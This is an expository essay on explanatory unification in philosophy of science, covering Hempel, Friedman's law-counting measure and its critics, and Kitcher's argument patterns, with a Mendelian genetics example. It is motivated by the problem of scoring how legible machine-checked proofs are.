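# Explanatory unification as a measure of understanding that does not depend on the reader

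## What a measure of understanding without a reader would have to do

Explanatory unification is a theory in the philosophy of science about how explanations give understanding. Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science makes the world more intelligible by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation. Newton's mechanics is the usual example. A physicist can use its small set of laws to derive how planets move, how stones fall and how gases behave, regularities that had looked unrelated. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), kept the general idea but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. For both, unification means deriving many accepted statements from few laws or argument patterns.

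Unification seems to depend only on what follows from what, not on any reader. That makes it attractive to anyone who wants to score how intelligible a machine-produced result is when a computer can check it but nobody can follow it. This problem has recently become pressing. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), for instance, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified a 17-million-line proof and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, gives a reason to expect more such proofs. The most important reward in training a machine to prove theorems is the proof checker's verdict, which does not depend on whether the proof is legible.

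A panel of mathematicians could grade legibility, but that is slow and the grades change with the panel. A model of a mathematician could do the grading instead, but its errors would affect the score. A score computed only from the structure of the results would avoid these problems, if such a score is possible. Philosophers were debating whether it is possible decades before the practical need arose.

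### Hempel's model, and where he put understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, set out the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), which treats an explanation as an argument. The conclusion describes the thing to be explained, and the premises state general laws, usually together with some particular conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the derivation must need at least one of the laws. The premises must also be true and testable by observation or experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mars, whose position at a later date follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. The model covers explanations of laws as well as events. For example, Galileo's law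 of free fall follows from Newton's laws plus the mass and radius of the Earth.

Carl Hempel deliberately kept any mention of a person out of these conditions. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel wrote that terms like "comprehensible" "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic". He assigned them to psychology, or to what he called the pragmatic side of explanation, which covers whatever depends on who is explaining what to whom. One of his examples is a man who could not see why his house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. That fact was presumably all the man needed to hear, but another listener might need to hear how a thermostat works, and a third might never have been puzzled.

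Hempel did not think this ruled out an objective account of explanation, and he argued by analogy with proof. An argument that satisfies a beginner in geometry may not count as a proof to a mathematician, whose own proof the beginner may not understand. Logicians nevertheless defined proof without referring to a reader, and their definition proved very fruitful. Hempel suggested that explanation could be defined in the same way.

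Hempel's analogy with proof seems weaker now than it did in 1965. A proof that only a computer can work through is still a proof in his impersonal sense, but it leaves people wanting an explanation. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) points out that a proof can certify that a conclusion follows without making it clear why the conclusion holds. The success of the impersonal concept of proof is therefore good evidence that correctness can be defined without reference to a reader, but not that understanding can.

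Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, collects passages in which Hempel makes understanding the aim of explanation. One from 1966, eight years before Friedman's paper, is about "an objective kind of insight" that comes from "systematic unification". To make Hempel consistent, Hu introduces ideal scientists who start out puzzled and can tell whether each premise is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the laws to other cases. An explanation is objectively good if it would give such scientists understanding, and any two of them would understand the same explanations.

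Appealing to an ideal scientist may well rescue Hempel, but it is a flawed basis for a score because an ideal scientist is still a reader, and somebody has to decide what that reader can follow. An ideal scientist with unlimited memory and patience could work through 17 million lines as easily as ten. If we limit the scientist's memory or patience, we are modelling people again.

### Friedman's reply

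Friedman agreed with Hempel that philosophers should look for a notion of explanation that does not vary capriciously from person to person, but he denied that they therefore had to give up understanding. He pointed out that "pragmatic" can mean either *psychological*, having to do with people's thoughts, beliefs and attitudes, or *subjective*, varying from one individual to the next. Understanding is certainly psychological, but Hempel's argument requires it to be subjective, which does not follow. Rational belief, for example, is psychological because believing is something that minds do, yet if a given body of evidence makes it rational to believe some sentence, it does so for anyone. Friedman saw no reason why "scientific understanding" could not have a similar sense, in which what is comprehensible is "constant for a relatively large class of people".

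The comparison with rational belief seems to imply a standard that holds for anyone, but Friedman claims only that it holds for a large class of people, without saying who belongs to that class or how one would find out. A quantity that is constant across trained physicists may be constant only because they resemble each other.

Another limit of the comparison is that two people with different evidence can rationally believe different things. If understanding is like rational belief in this respect too, it will be the same for everyone who starts from the same accepted statements but may differ for people who start from others.

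Hempel offered one link between his model and understanding. He held that a deductive-nomological argument shows that, given the laws and the circumstances, one should have expected the event, and in that sense one understands why it happened. Friedman thought this plainly failed. A falling barometer gives excellent grounds for expecting a storm, and Koplik spots give excellent grounds for expecting measles, but neither helps anyone understand why the storm or the measles came. The proposal hardly makes sense for general laws, since a law does not occur at a particular time. "Expecting" a law can only mean having grounds to believe it, and one can have those grounds without understanding why the law holds.

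### Why familiarity and fashion will not do

Familiarity, like expectation, does not seem to be the source of understanding. The physicist P. W. Bridgman held that to explain something is to reduce it to elements so familiar that we are no longer curious about them. The kinetic theory of gases seems to fit this view, since it treats a gas as a swarm of tiny billiard balls. But much of physics explains familiar things by less familiar ones. Everyone has seen light reflect and bend, and physicists explain this by the behaviour of electromagnetic waves, which is much stranger. Friedman also observed that most people live with a refrigerator for decades without understanding why it does what it does, so a thing can be familiar and still be mysterious.

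Hempel had already made much the same case, with a better example. Everyone is familiar with the dark night sky, but in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers showed that, on a few simple assumptions about a static universe evenly filled with stars, the whole sky should be bright at all hours. The explanation Hempel cites is the expansion of the universe, a much less familiar idea than the darkness it explains. He also noticed that familiarity can satisfy people without explaining anything. Some writers accounted for telepathy by a common subconscious that connects individual minds as the seabed connects islands, a comforting picture that no observation could count against. This matters for designing a legibility score because the easiest proxy to compute, how closely a text resembles what its readers have already seen, measures familiarity.

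In Michael Scriven's subtler version, an explanation connects the puzzling thing to something the questioner already *understands*. Friedman replied that explanations in physics end with the behaviour of fundamental particles, which nobody understands in the relevant sense. That behaviour is a brute fact, yet it explains other things perfectly well.

The remaining rival, which Friedman called the intellectual fashion view ("rather uncharitably" by his own account), is harder to dismiss. According to Stephen Toulmin, every scientific tradition treats some phenomena as natural and in need of no explanation, and explains others by relating them to those. N. R. Hanson described how a theory comes to set the standard of intelligibility for everything else. It starts as a black box, used only for calculation, becomes a grey box as its predictions succeed, and finally becomes a glass box after connecting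 areas of research that used to be separate.

Friedman conceded that this view has a lot of historical support. The same theory has been an explanation to one scientist and a computational trick to another. He objected that one would *like* a sense of understanding in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provide it, and that one should try every means of finding such a sense before giving up. He allowed that the fashion view "may ultimately be the best that we can do". This is a decent reason for a research programme, but it does not refute Hanson. If Hanson was right, a proof that is opaque today could be a model of clarity in thirty years without a line of it changing, and a score computed from the lines alone would be the same on both dates.

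### What Friedman asked of a theory of explanation

Friedman drew three conditions from these failures. A theory of explanation should be *general*, so that most of the scientific theories everyone regards as explanatory count as explanatory. The familiarity view fails here because it would exclude most of modern physics. A theory should also be *objective*, so that what counts as an explanation does not depend on the idiosyncrasies and changing tastes of scientists or periods. The fashion view falls short on this condition. Finally, a theory should *connect explanation with understanding* by describing what kind of understanding explanations provide and how they provide it, which is where Hempel's model is weakest.

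Friedman proposed measuring understanding by the reduction in the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given, and then turned this idea into a formal count. Its great advantage here is that it places understanding in the whole picture of nature, so nobody has to find the basic laws natural, even when they are as strange as those of quantum mechanics.

It is hard for a measure to be both objective and connected with understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for philosophers such as Hempel and Kitcher, who hold that a remark like "my knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" explains by conveying part of an ideal derivation that the speaker has never seen. How can a structure contribute to someone's understanding if that person is unaware of it? The same question applies to a body of results whose unity nobody has noticed. De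 Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, start from the opposite position to Hempel's. They define a proof as something that must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, so by their definition a score that doesn't depend on the reader measures the wrong thing.

The unificationist's best answer is probably that the score measures how much there is to understand, but not whether anyone has understood it. This is coherent, but it is a weaker claim than people usually want from a legibility score.

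### Three senses of "independent of the audience"

So far "objective" has covered several things that can come apart. A score might be audience-independent in any of three senses.

- **Independent of a person's psychology.** The score does not vary with a reader's memory, training, taste or sense of what is familiar. This is what Hempel and Friedman were mostly arguing about.
- **Independent of the accepted corpus.** The corpus, written *K*, is the set of statements accepted at a given time, over which one measures unification. A score is independent in this sense if it stays put when the community changes its mind.
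- **Independent of the language.** Restating the same content in other words or another notation leaves the score where it was.

Friedman's approach depends more on people's beliefs than Hempel's does. Its corpus, *K*, is the set of laws that the scientific community accepts, so it is free of any individual's quirks but not of the community's beliefs. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only well-confirmed premises but decided to require true ones, because otherwise an account could be a correct explanation in one decade and stop being one in the next. Kitcher raises the related question of whether a single standard determines what makes one fact relevant to explaining another, or whether the standard varies between sciences and epochs.

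The number of laws in a theory depends on how they are written. The Boyle–Charles law for gases, Graham's law of diffusion, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion (counted as one) are four laws. Joining them with "and" turns them into a single sentence, but nobody understands any more than before. One law can also be split into two, because any law *S* is logically equivalent to the pair "*P*" and "if *P* then *S*", where *P* is any consequence of *S*. Friedman recognized this problem, and much of his formal apparatus exists to deal with it.

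Building a score requires fixing a corpus, choosing a unit to count, deciding how to weigh the counts and testing the result. Any of these steps can reintroduce dependence on the audience. A score that doesn't depend on readers' psychology may still depend on their corpus or language, so each step needs to be checked for all three.

### The tower and the salt

Two stock examples serve as tests for any such measure, and Hempel's model fails both.

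The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger raised the *asymmetry problem*. One can derive the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light, and the derivation explains the shadow. One can just as validly derive the tower's height from the length of the shadow and the same elevation and laws, but the shadow does not explain why the tower is that tall.

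The *irrelevance problem* comes from an example by Henry Kyburg in which a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can derive that this sample dissolved. The derivation does not explain why it dissolved, because the spell made no difference.

Hempel did not accept that the backward derivation was a failure. He discussed a similar case, the simple pendulum, whose period *t* depends on its length *l* by the law *t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of free fall. One can calculate a period of about two seconds from a length of 100 centimetres, or calculate the length from the period. People readily say that the length explains the period, but are reluctant to say that the period explains the length. On Hu's reconstruction, Hempel thought they were reluctant because they are more used to causal explanations,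 and he held that not every explanation is causal.

If Hempel was right, the usual verdict on the tower is a fact about an audience, so a measure adjusted to reproduce that verdict also depends on the audience. Most philosophers of science have accepted the verdict, but their only evidence is that nearly everyone who considers the case judges it the same way, which shows only agreement across "a relatively large class of people."

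## Counting the laws left unexplained: Friedman's measure

Friedman built his measure around the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this, physicists can derive that gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman thought that if the theory explained only this law, it would add nothing to anyone's understanding, because physicists would just have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same laws of mechanics also explain Graham's law, about how fast gases diffuse, and, within limits, the specific heats of gases (how much heat it takes to warm them), so physicists are left with one brute fact instead of three. Kepler's laws and Galileo's law also follow from mechanics.

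The philosopher William Kneale wrote in 1949 that explaining laws reduces the number of independent laws we need to assume. Friedman later added a way to count them.

### What counts as one law

The corpus *K* includes every law that follows from the accepted ones, so it is infinite, and no theory can reduce the number of laws in it. A theory might still reduce the number of *independent* laws, but logical independence doesn't give a definite count, because anyone can combine several laws into one or split one into several.

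Friedman instead defined independence in terms of evidence. A law *S* is *acceptable independently* of a law *Q* if some grounds are sufficient for accepting *S* but not for accepting *Q*. If *S* entails *Q*, then *S* is never acceptable independently of *Q*, because sufficient grounds for *S* are also sufficient for whatever follows from it. But *Q* can easily be acceptable independently of *S*. For example, experiments on gases can justify the Boyle–Charles law without justifying the whole of mechanics.

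Suppose someone splits mechanics into two laws, the Boyle–Charles law and "if the Boyle–Charles law holds, then the laws of mechanics hold". Probably the only reason to believe the conditional is that one already believes mechanics. If so, the conditional is not acceptable independently of mechanics, and the split does not count. By contrast, the conjunction of the Boyle–Charles law and Kepler's laws does count as more than one law, because measurements on gases support one part, astronomical observations support the other, and neither body of evidence is enough to support the whole conjunction.

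A great deal depends on this notion, and Friedman admitted that he didn't have "anything very illuminating to say" about it.

### The definitions and the sum

The rest of the apparatus follows from independent acceptability.

- A *partition* of a law *S* is a set of laws that together are logically equivalent to *S*, each of them acceptable independently of *S*.
- A law is *K-atomic* if it has no partition.
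- A *K-partition* of a set of laws is a set of K-atomic laws logically equivalent to it. Friedman assumes that every set has one.
- The *K-cardinality* of a set, K-card, is the size of its smallest K-partition.
- A law *S* *reduces* a set Δ if K-card(Δ ∪ {*S*}) < K-card(Δ), so that fewer atomic laws are enough once *S* is included.

Let *C* be the conjunction of the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws. Separate evidence supports each of the four, so they form a partition of *C*, and Friedman says K-card({*C*}) is "at least 4". It could be higher because the parts may divide further. Kepler's laws, for example, are three laws. Adding *C* to the set of its four conjuncts does not change the count, since the conjuncts together are equivalent to *C*.

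Suppose that the laws of mechanics, *M*, are a single K-atomic law. The four laws on their own have a count of 4. Adding *M* reduces the count to 1, because *M* entails the other four and the enlarged set is therefore equivalent to {*M*}.

This is the most favourable way to count. The laws of mechanics do not mention gases, so deriving the Boyle–Charles law also requires a premise connecting gases with molecules, known as a "bridge law". In *Explanation = unification?* (2017), a close re-examination of Friedman's theory, Roche and Sober point out that the count could rise if every derivation needed its own bridge law. *M* and four bridge laws would then replace the original four laws, raising the count from four to five. In this example the gas laws can share a bridge law, so the total probably falls, but not to 1.

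To get from counting to explaining, write con(*S*) for the set of consequences of *S* that are acceptable independently of *S*. Friedman's first definition, D1, is:

*S*₁ explains *S*₂ if and only if *S*₂ is in con(*S*₁) and *S*₁ reduces con(*S*₁).

Mechanics passes this test and the conjunction *C* fails it. Hempel and Oppenheim had conceded in a footnote that they had no account of how one law explains another, because a conjunction of two laws entails each of them without explaining either. D1 made real progress by giving a reason why the conjunction explains neither law. Accepting it leaves people with just as many separate facts as before.

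Friedman then decided that D1 was too strict. If someone joins mechanics to an unrelated law of genetics, the conjunction reduces nothing, so by D1 it no longer explains the Boyle–Charles law. He thought an irrelevant addition should not destroy a good explanation, and weakened the definition to D1′:

*S*₁ explains *S*₂ if and only if some partition of *S*₁ has a member *S*ᵢ such that *S*₂ is in con(*S*ᵢ) and *S*ᵢ reduces con(*S*ᵢ).

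In other words, only one part of *S*₁ needs to do the explaining. Taken literally, D1′ implies that a K-atomic law explains nothing by itself, because such a law has no partition. Allowing {*S*₁} to count as a partition of *S*₁ fixes this. A more serious worry is that the definition may not have been worth weakening at all. Roche and Sober find the principle behind D1′ implausible because the added law may have nothing to do with the case. The magician's spell on the salt is also an irrelevant addition to a good explanation.

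### Understanding as global

Friedman concluded from the count that the understanding science provides is global rather than local. He used this to answer an old complaint that science explains nothing, because it only replaces one puzzling phenomenon with another. The standard reply is that scientists explain phenomena one at a time, and that something unexplained can still explain other things. Friedman thought this was not quite adequate, since the critic can still ask how our *total* understanding has grown. He answered that the new phenomenon is more comprehensive than the old one, which leaves fewer phenomena that we simply have to accept.

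Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation: Causation and Unification*, contrasts Friedman's view with local explanation, such as saying that a penny conducts electricity because it is made of copper and copper conducts. Nobody needs to survey the rest of science to give that explanation, but on Friedman's view one has to look at the whole body of knowledge to see whether the number of assumptions has gone down.

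Salmon thought the two approaches were compatible. In one of his examples, a boy on a plane is holding a helium balloon on a string, and the balloon moves forward when the plane accelerates for take-off. One explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air and raises the pressure at the back of the cabin. The balloon has less inertia than the air it displaces, so it moves towards the thinner air in front. Another explanation uses Einstein's principle of equivalence. Acceleration is physically equivalent to a gravitational field, so the balloon moves forward for the same reason that it normally rises. Salmon regarded both explanations as legitimate, though only the one based on pressure would be any use to the boy. So an explanation that unifies more may help a particular listener less.

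Friedman's definitions are less global than his philosophy, since D1 compares counts over con(*S*), the consequences of a single law, rather than over *K*. It could hardly use *K*, because an accepted law is already in *K* and adding it changes nothing. A more natural score for a whole body of results is K-card(*K*), the smallest number of atomic laws equivalent to everything accepted. The definitions allow this score, although Friedman does not use it to define explanation.

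### Why only atomic laws can explain

Two years later Kitcher (1976), in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification*, showed that the definitions exclude too much. Suppose a law *S* has a partition into *A* and *B*. *S* entails both, since together they are equivalent to it, and by the definition of a partition both are acceptable independently of *S*. *A* and *B* are therefore already in con(*S*), so con(*S*) entails *S*. Adding *S* to a set that already entails it cannot change the count. This means that *S* reduces nothing and, by D1, explains nothing, so only K-atomic laws can explain.

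Many good explanations rely on several laws. Kitcher's example is the explanation of the law of adiabatic expansion, which describes an ideal gas that expands without gaining or losing heat. By the first law of thermodynamics, the work the gas does comes from its internal energy. Assuming that this energy is proportional to the temperature, *nC*ᵥ*dT* = −*P dV*, where *n* is the amount of gas and *C*ᵥ its heat capacity at constant volume. The Boyle–Charles law, *PV* = *nRT*, links the change in temperature to changes in pressure and volume through *P dV* + *V dP* = *nR dT*. Eliminating the temperature gives *dP*/*P* = −γ *dV*/*V*, with γ = 1 + *R*/*C*ᵥ, so *PV*ᵞ stays constant.

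The derivation needs both the first law and the Boyle–Charles law, and physicists have separate evidence for each, so their conjunction has a partition and, by D1, explains nothing. D1′ doesn't help, because it allows a conjunction to explain only what one of its parts could explain alone.

The objection also threatens Friedman's starting example. He described *M* as "the conjunction of the laws of mechanics", and deriving Kepler's laws requires both Newton's law of gravitation and his laws of motion. If physicists have separate evidence for these laws, then on Friedman's account Newton's theory does not explain the orbits of the planets, and the account fails his own demand for generality.

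Salmon doubted that any fundamental law is K-atomic. He divided the law of gravitation into three parts, which cover two bodies of astronomical size, one astronomical body and one smaller one, and two smaller bodies. The motions of the planets and the moon support the first part. Falling objects, such as Newton's apple, support the second. Henry Cavendish's torsion-balance experiment, which measured the attraction between lead spheres, supports the third. The law of gravitation thus counts as at least three laws, and Salmon thought virtually any universal statement could be divided in the same way. If he was right, then by Kitcher's argument no fundamental law explains anything.

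In a letter to Salmon, quoted by Roche and Sober, Friedman replied that we generally accept the parts only because they follow from the whole law. If we have tested each part directly, he wrote, the general law is "just a summary of what we already know" and does not explain them. Salmon objected that this makes atomicity too subjective. Roche and Sober agree, and add that the reply contradicts Friedman's own definition, D1. Under D1, a law explains only those consequences that are acceptable independently of it, so it does not explain parts that we accept only because they follow from it.

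The reply also has a strange consequence for gravitation. Before Cavendish's experiment, physicists' main reason for believing that small bodies attract each other was presumably that Newton's general law implied it. Cavendish's direct confirmation would have helped to turn the law from an explanation into a summary. The score would then fall as the evidence improved, and it is hard to see why a law should explain less after passing another test.

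### Two attempts at repair

Philosophers usually think these problems defeated Friedman's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* mentions its technical problems briefly and moves on to Kitcher's argument patterns. Some philosophers have still tried to defend Friedman's way of counting laws. Gemes (1994), in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, argued that a stricter notion of a law's content protects Friedman's account from Kitcher's counterexamples. Roche and Sober disagree, because even on Gemes's definition no conjunction is K-atomic, and explanations that need two laws are still excluded.

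Roche and Sober's own repair drops the requirement that whatever explains must be atomic. They define a stricter kind of entailment, in which *X* relevantly entails *Y* if *X* entails *Y* and no term in *X* is idle. A term is idle at some place in *X* if one could replace it there with any other term of the same grammatical type and *Y* would still follow. "*F* and *G*" entails *F*, but *G* is idle, so the entailment is not relevant. "*F*, and if *F* then *G*" relevantly entails *G*, because the inference depends on every part. They then replace ordinary entailment with relevant entailment in D1, so that con(*S*) contains only what *S* relevantly entails.

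Requiring relevant entailment resolves the gas example. The conjunction of the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics does not relevantly entail either conjunct, so its set of consequences includes the law of adiabatic expansion but neither conjunct. If at least two other independent laws also follow by relevant entailment, the set has a count of at least 3 without the conjunction and 2 with it. The conjunction then explains adiabatic expansion but not its own conjuncts. This requirement seems sensible, because accepting two laws simplifies things only if they yield at least three others.

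The repair creates a problem for anyone who wants an objective score, because relevant entailment depends on wording. "*F*, and if *F* then *G*" is logically equivalent to "*F* and *G*", yet only the longer version relevantly entails *G*. A score that uses this relation therefore depends on how the laws are worded, and in that respect is not independent of the audience, unless someone also sets a standard way to write them.

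The repair also splits Friedman's best example into two separate explanations. Gravitation plays no part in deriving the Boyle–Charles law, so the laws of motion joined with the law of gravitation do not relevantly entail it. The laws of motion alone would have to explain the gases, and a larger conjunction would explain the planets. But Friedman was impressed that one body of theory covers both, and counting each conjunction separately misses this overlap.

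### Whose evidence?

Roche and Sober think the deeper problem is the notion of independent acceptability, which Kitcher did not question. They suppose that evidence suffices for accepting a law when it raises the law's probability above some unspecified threshold of at least 0.5. They then imagine two situations in which people accept exactly the same laws: a K-atomic law, such as mechanics (on Friedman's assumption), and two of its consequences, such as the Boyle–Charles law and Galileo's law.

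Two situations can involve the same laws and the same derivations but different evidence. In the first, people have done separate experiments on gases and on falling bodies, and also have evidence for mechanics as a whole. Mechanics then has two independently acceptable consequences, so the count falls from 2 to 1, and mechanics explains the Boyle–Charles law. In the second, people have only the evidence for mechanics as a whole, and accept the laws about gases and falling bodies because they follow from it. Mechanics then has no independently acceptable consequences and explains neither law.

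Roche and Sober object that whether one law explains another should not depend on who has done which experiments. Causes produced their effects long before anyone had evidence that they did, and a derivation that explains a law need not mention the evidence for its premises. Friedman's definition also implies that if scientists first predicted a law from a theory, the theory cannot explain that law until they have tested the law separately.

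Roche and Sober prove that an obvious remedy, asking what evidence there *could* be instead of what evidence people have, makes independent acceptability too easy to satisfy. If any possible evidence will do, *S* is acceptable independently of *Q* whenever *S* does not entail *Q*, and independent acceptability reduces to the logical independence Friedman had already rejected. Any law of the form "all *F* are *G*" then splits into "all *F* that are *H* are *G*" and "all *F* that are not *H* are *G*", since neither half entails the whole. Under this definition no law is K-atomic, so no law explains anything. They tried one other definition of sufficient evidence, which also requires the evidence to raise the law's probability, and it failed in the same way.

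As a criticism of a theory of explanation this seems right to me—

whether mechanics explains the gas law is surely a question about gases, not about the history of experiments on them. The dependence on evidence is easier to defend if the aim is to measure how much a community's picture of the world has become simpler. People who never had to accept the Boyle–Charles law as a separate fact have not been spared one.

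That defence makes the count relative to a corpus, and a list of accepted laws is not enough to determine the count. Two communities that accept the same laws can get different counts if they hold different evidence, and so can members of one community. The count still does not depend on the audience's psychology, but computing it requires a record of which evidence supports which laws and a decision about how much evidence is enough.

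## Counting argument patterns: Kitcher's measure step by step

A measure that counts patterns of argument instead of laws needs no record of the evidence. Kitcher (1981) developed such a measure in *Explanatory Unification*, five years after criticizing Friedman's count, and his 1989 paper sets it out in more detail. He kept Friedman's idea that the best explanations get as much as possible from as little as possible, but measured "little" by the number of patterns. Kitcher wrote that science advances understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena "using the same patterns of derivation again and again".

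One reason for the change comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who noted that students often know all the equations of a theory but still cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter. Kitcher thought these students lack a grasp of the arguments in which the equations appear. Another reason is that some successful sciences have very few laws. Between about 1910 and 1953, classical geneticists worked mostly on cases where Mendel's laws were false or too simple to apply, and their papers contain hardly any statements about all genes. A count of laws would be almost zero, even though geneticists were solving one problem after another in much the same way.

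### From the corpus to a pattern

The procedure starts with the corpus *K*, which Kitcher assumes to be consistent and to include everything that follows from its members. A *systematization* of *K* is any set of arguments that derives some members of *K* from others. The aim is to find the best systematization, called the *explanatory store* *E*(*K*). Its arguments are the explanations that people who accept *K* ought to accept. Kitcher treats the correctness of those explanations as a separate question, which he answers by appeal to what science would accept in the long run.

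A derivation is acceptable only if every step is deductively valid and every premise belongs to *K*. This requirement is an idealization, because physicists still explain trajectories with Newtonian mechanics although they no longer believe it is exactly true. Kitcher handles this by treating many explanations as derivations about ideal systems. A cannonball, for example, becomes a point particle moving in a vacuum above a perfectly flat plain, where the range is greatest at a launch angle of 45 degrees. A separate estimate covers how far real cannons depart from this ideal. Anyone computing the score must therefore decide which idealized statements belong in *K*.

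Hempel treated an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion. Kitcher treats it as a sequence of statements, with a record of which are premises and how each of the others follows from earlier ones. Two derivations can take different routes from the same premises to the same conclusion, and the measure is meant to capture routes that recur.

To describe a route without its subject matter, replace some of the non-logical words in each sentence with dummy letters. "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*". (An allele is a variant of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for it if both its copies of the gene are that variant.) The result is a *schematic sentence*. An *argument pattern* then consists of:

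- a *schematic argument*, which is a sequence of schematic sentences;
- *filling instructions*, which specify what may replace each dummy letter, for example that *A* must give way to the name of an allele and *P* to the name of a trait;
- a *classification*, which records which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

A derivation fits the pattern if it has the same number of lines, each line is made by filling in the corresponding schematic sentence as instructed, and each line plays the role the classification gives it.

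### A pattern from genetics

Kitcher's first full example, which he labels "Mendel", reconstructs how geneticists around 1900 worked out what traits to expect among the offspring of given parents. In slightly simplified wording, its lines are:

1. There are two alleles, *A* and *a*, with *A* dominant and *a* recessive.
2. Individuals with *AA* or *Aa* have trait *P*, and individuals with *aa* have trait *P*′.
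3. Each individual in the pedigree has a stated genotype (its pair of alleles). A check that lines 2 and 3 agree with the traits on record accompanies this line.
4. An individual passes either one of its two alleles to a given offspring with probability ½.
5. For each cross in the pedigree, the expected distribution of genotypes among the offspring is *D*.
6. For each cross in the pedigree, the expected distribution of traits among the offspring is *E*.

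The filling instructions require names of alleles for *A* and *a*, names of traits for *P* and *P*′, and explicit lists of relative frequencies for *D* and *E*. According to the classification, lines 1 to 4 are premises, line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and line 6 follows from lines 2 and 5.

Suppose pea plants have red or white blossoms, and *R*, the allele for red, is dominant over *r*. If both parents are *Rr*, each passes on *R* half the time, so line 5 gives ¼ *RR*, ½ *Rr* and ¼ *rr*. The *RR* and *Rr* plants are red, so line 6 gives ¾ red and ¼ white. These are expected proportions. On Kitcher's account, explaining how many plants in a particular garden actually turned out red would require tracing how the genes passed from parents to offspring in that garden.

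Later geneticists revised the pattern instead of discarding it. A refined version covers traits that depend on several genes and adds a law that genes at different locations are inherited independently. The version named after Thomas Hunt Morgan replaces this law with a schematic sentence in which the probability that two alleles are inherited together may take any value from 0.5 to 1. The final version, "Watson–Crick", also lets the ½ in line 4 vary, and derives the connection between genotype and trait from DNA sequences and cell biology. It contains neither of the general laws about inheritance, although it covers far more cases than the original pattern.

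### From patterns to a ranking

A *generating set* for a systematization is a set of patterns such that every derivation in the systematization fits at least one of them. Kitcher considers only *complete* generating sets, meaning that the systematization includes every acceptable derivation that fits one of the patterns. This requirement rules out using a pattern selectively. Kitcher suggests that someone has incoherent views about explanation if they explain the path of Mars with a certain pattern and agree that accepted premises yield the path of Venus by the same pattern, but deny that the Venus derivation explains anything.

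A systematization usually has several complete generating sets. Its *basis* is the one that best meets the criteria for unification. The last step is to rank the bases of the acceptable systematizations by the same criteria. *E*(*K*) is the systematization whose basis ranks highest.

Unifying power rises with the number of conclusions and the stringency of the patterns, and falls with the number of patterns. Stringency matters because a very loose pattern would otherwise score highest. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, gives the example of deriving any statement from the premise that God wills it, which would cover everything with a single pattern. But a pattern so strict that only one derivation fits it unifies nothing.

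There is no formula for combining the factors. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, a critic of the unification theory, notes that the omission is deliberate. In place of a formula, Kitcher offers five principles, given here in plain words:

- U: of two acceptable systematizations of *K*, choose the one with greater unifying power.
- C: one set of patterns has greater unifying power than another if it is at least as good on all three factors and better on at least one. To be at least as good, it must yield every conclusion that the other set yields, and it must be possible to pair each of its patterns with a different pattern in the other set that is no more stringent.
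- T: of two patterns with the same classification, one is more stringent if it permits only fillings that the other permits, and at some place permits fewer. Having a fixed term where the other pattern has a dummy letter also makes a pattern more stringent.
- R: if one pattern leaves a step to general principles of some kind, and another spells out the intermediate lines, the second is more stringent as long as it rules out some ways of making the step.
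- O: for any two sets of patterns, some set does at least as well as both of them on all three factors.

A pattern that Kitcher attributes to Darwin can illustrate R. It explains why nearly every member of a group has some trait. Its premises include that the trait was heritable, that the group's ancestors varied in it, and that those who had it could expect to leave more offspring. The next step is the conclusion that the trait became more common in every generation. Population genetics supplies equations for this step, so a pattern that includes them is more stringent if they rule out some of the looser ways of taking the step.

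C checks whether one set of conclusions contains the other, rather than counting the conclusions in each. This is sensible because the sets may be infinite. A law of motion, for example, yields a planet's position at every moment. But C therefore cannot rank two systematizations if each explains something the other does not.

Every pattern in the better set needs its own partner in the worse set, so C can never rank a larger set of patterns above a smaller one, however much more the larger set explains. For example, C does not rank Newton's mechanics above the empty systematization, which uses no patterns and explains nothing. Because C is only a sufficient condition for greater unifying power, Kitcher need not conclude that Newton's mechanics is no better, but his principles do not establish that it is better.

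### Twelve pea crosses

An invented example shows how easily the factors conflict. Suppose a small corpus covers three pairs of pea traits: red or white flowers, round or wrinkled seeds, and tall or short plants. For each pair, it contains the premises for four crosses (*AA* × *aa*, *Aa* × *Aa*, *Aa* × *aa* and *AA* × *Aa*). This gives twelve results to derive, each an expected distribution of traits.

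The Mendel pattern yields all twelve if its filling instructions permit any of the three pairs. One could instead use three special patterns with the same lines and classification. The flower pattern permits only flower colours and their alleles, the seed pattern only seed shapes and theirs, and the height pattern only heights and theirs. Each permits only some of the fillings that the general pattern permits, so each is more stringent by T.

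| | One general pattern | Three special patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Results derived | 12 | the same 12 |
| Number of patterns | 1 | 3 |
| Stringency of each pattern | lower | higher |

C ranks neither set above the other. The general set cannot rank higher, because its one pattern is less stringent than any special pattern it could be paired with. The special set cannot rank higher because each of its three patterns must be paired with a different pattern, and the general set has only one.

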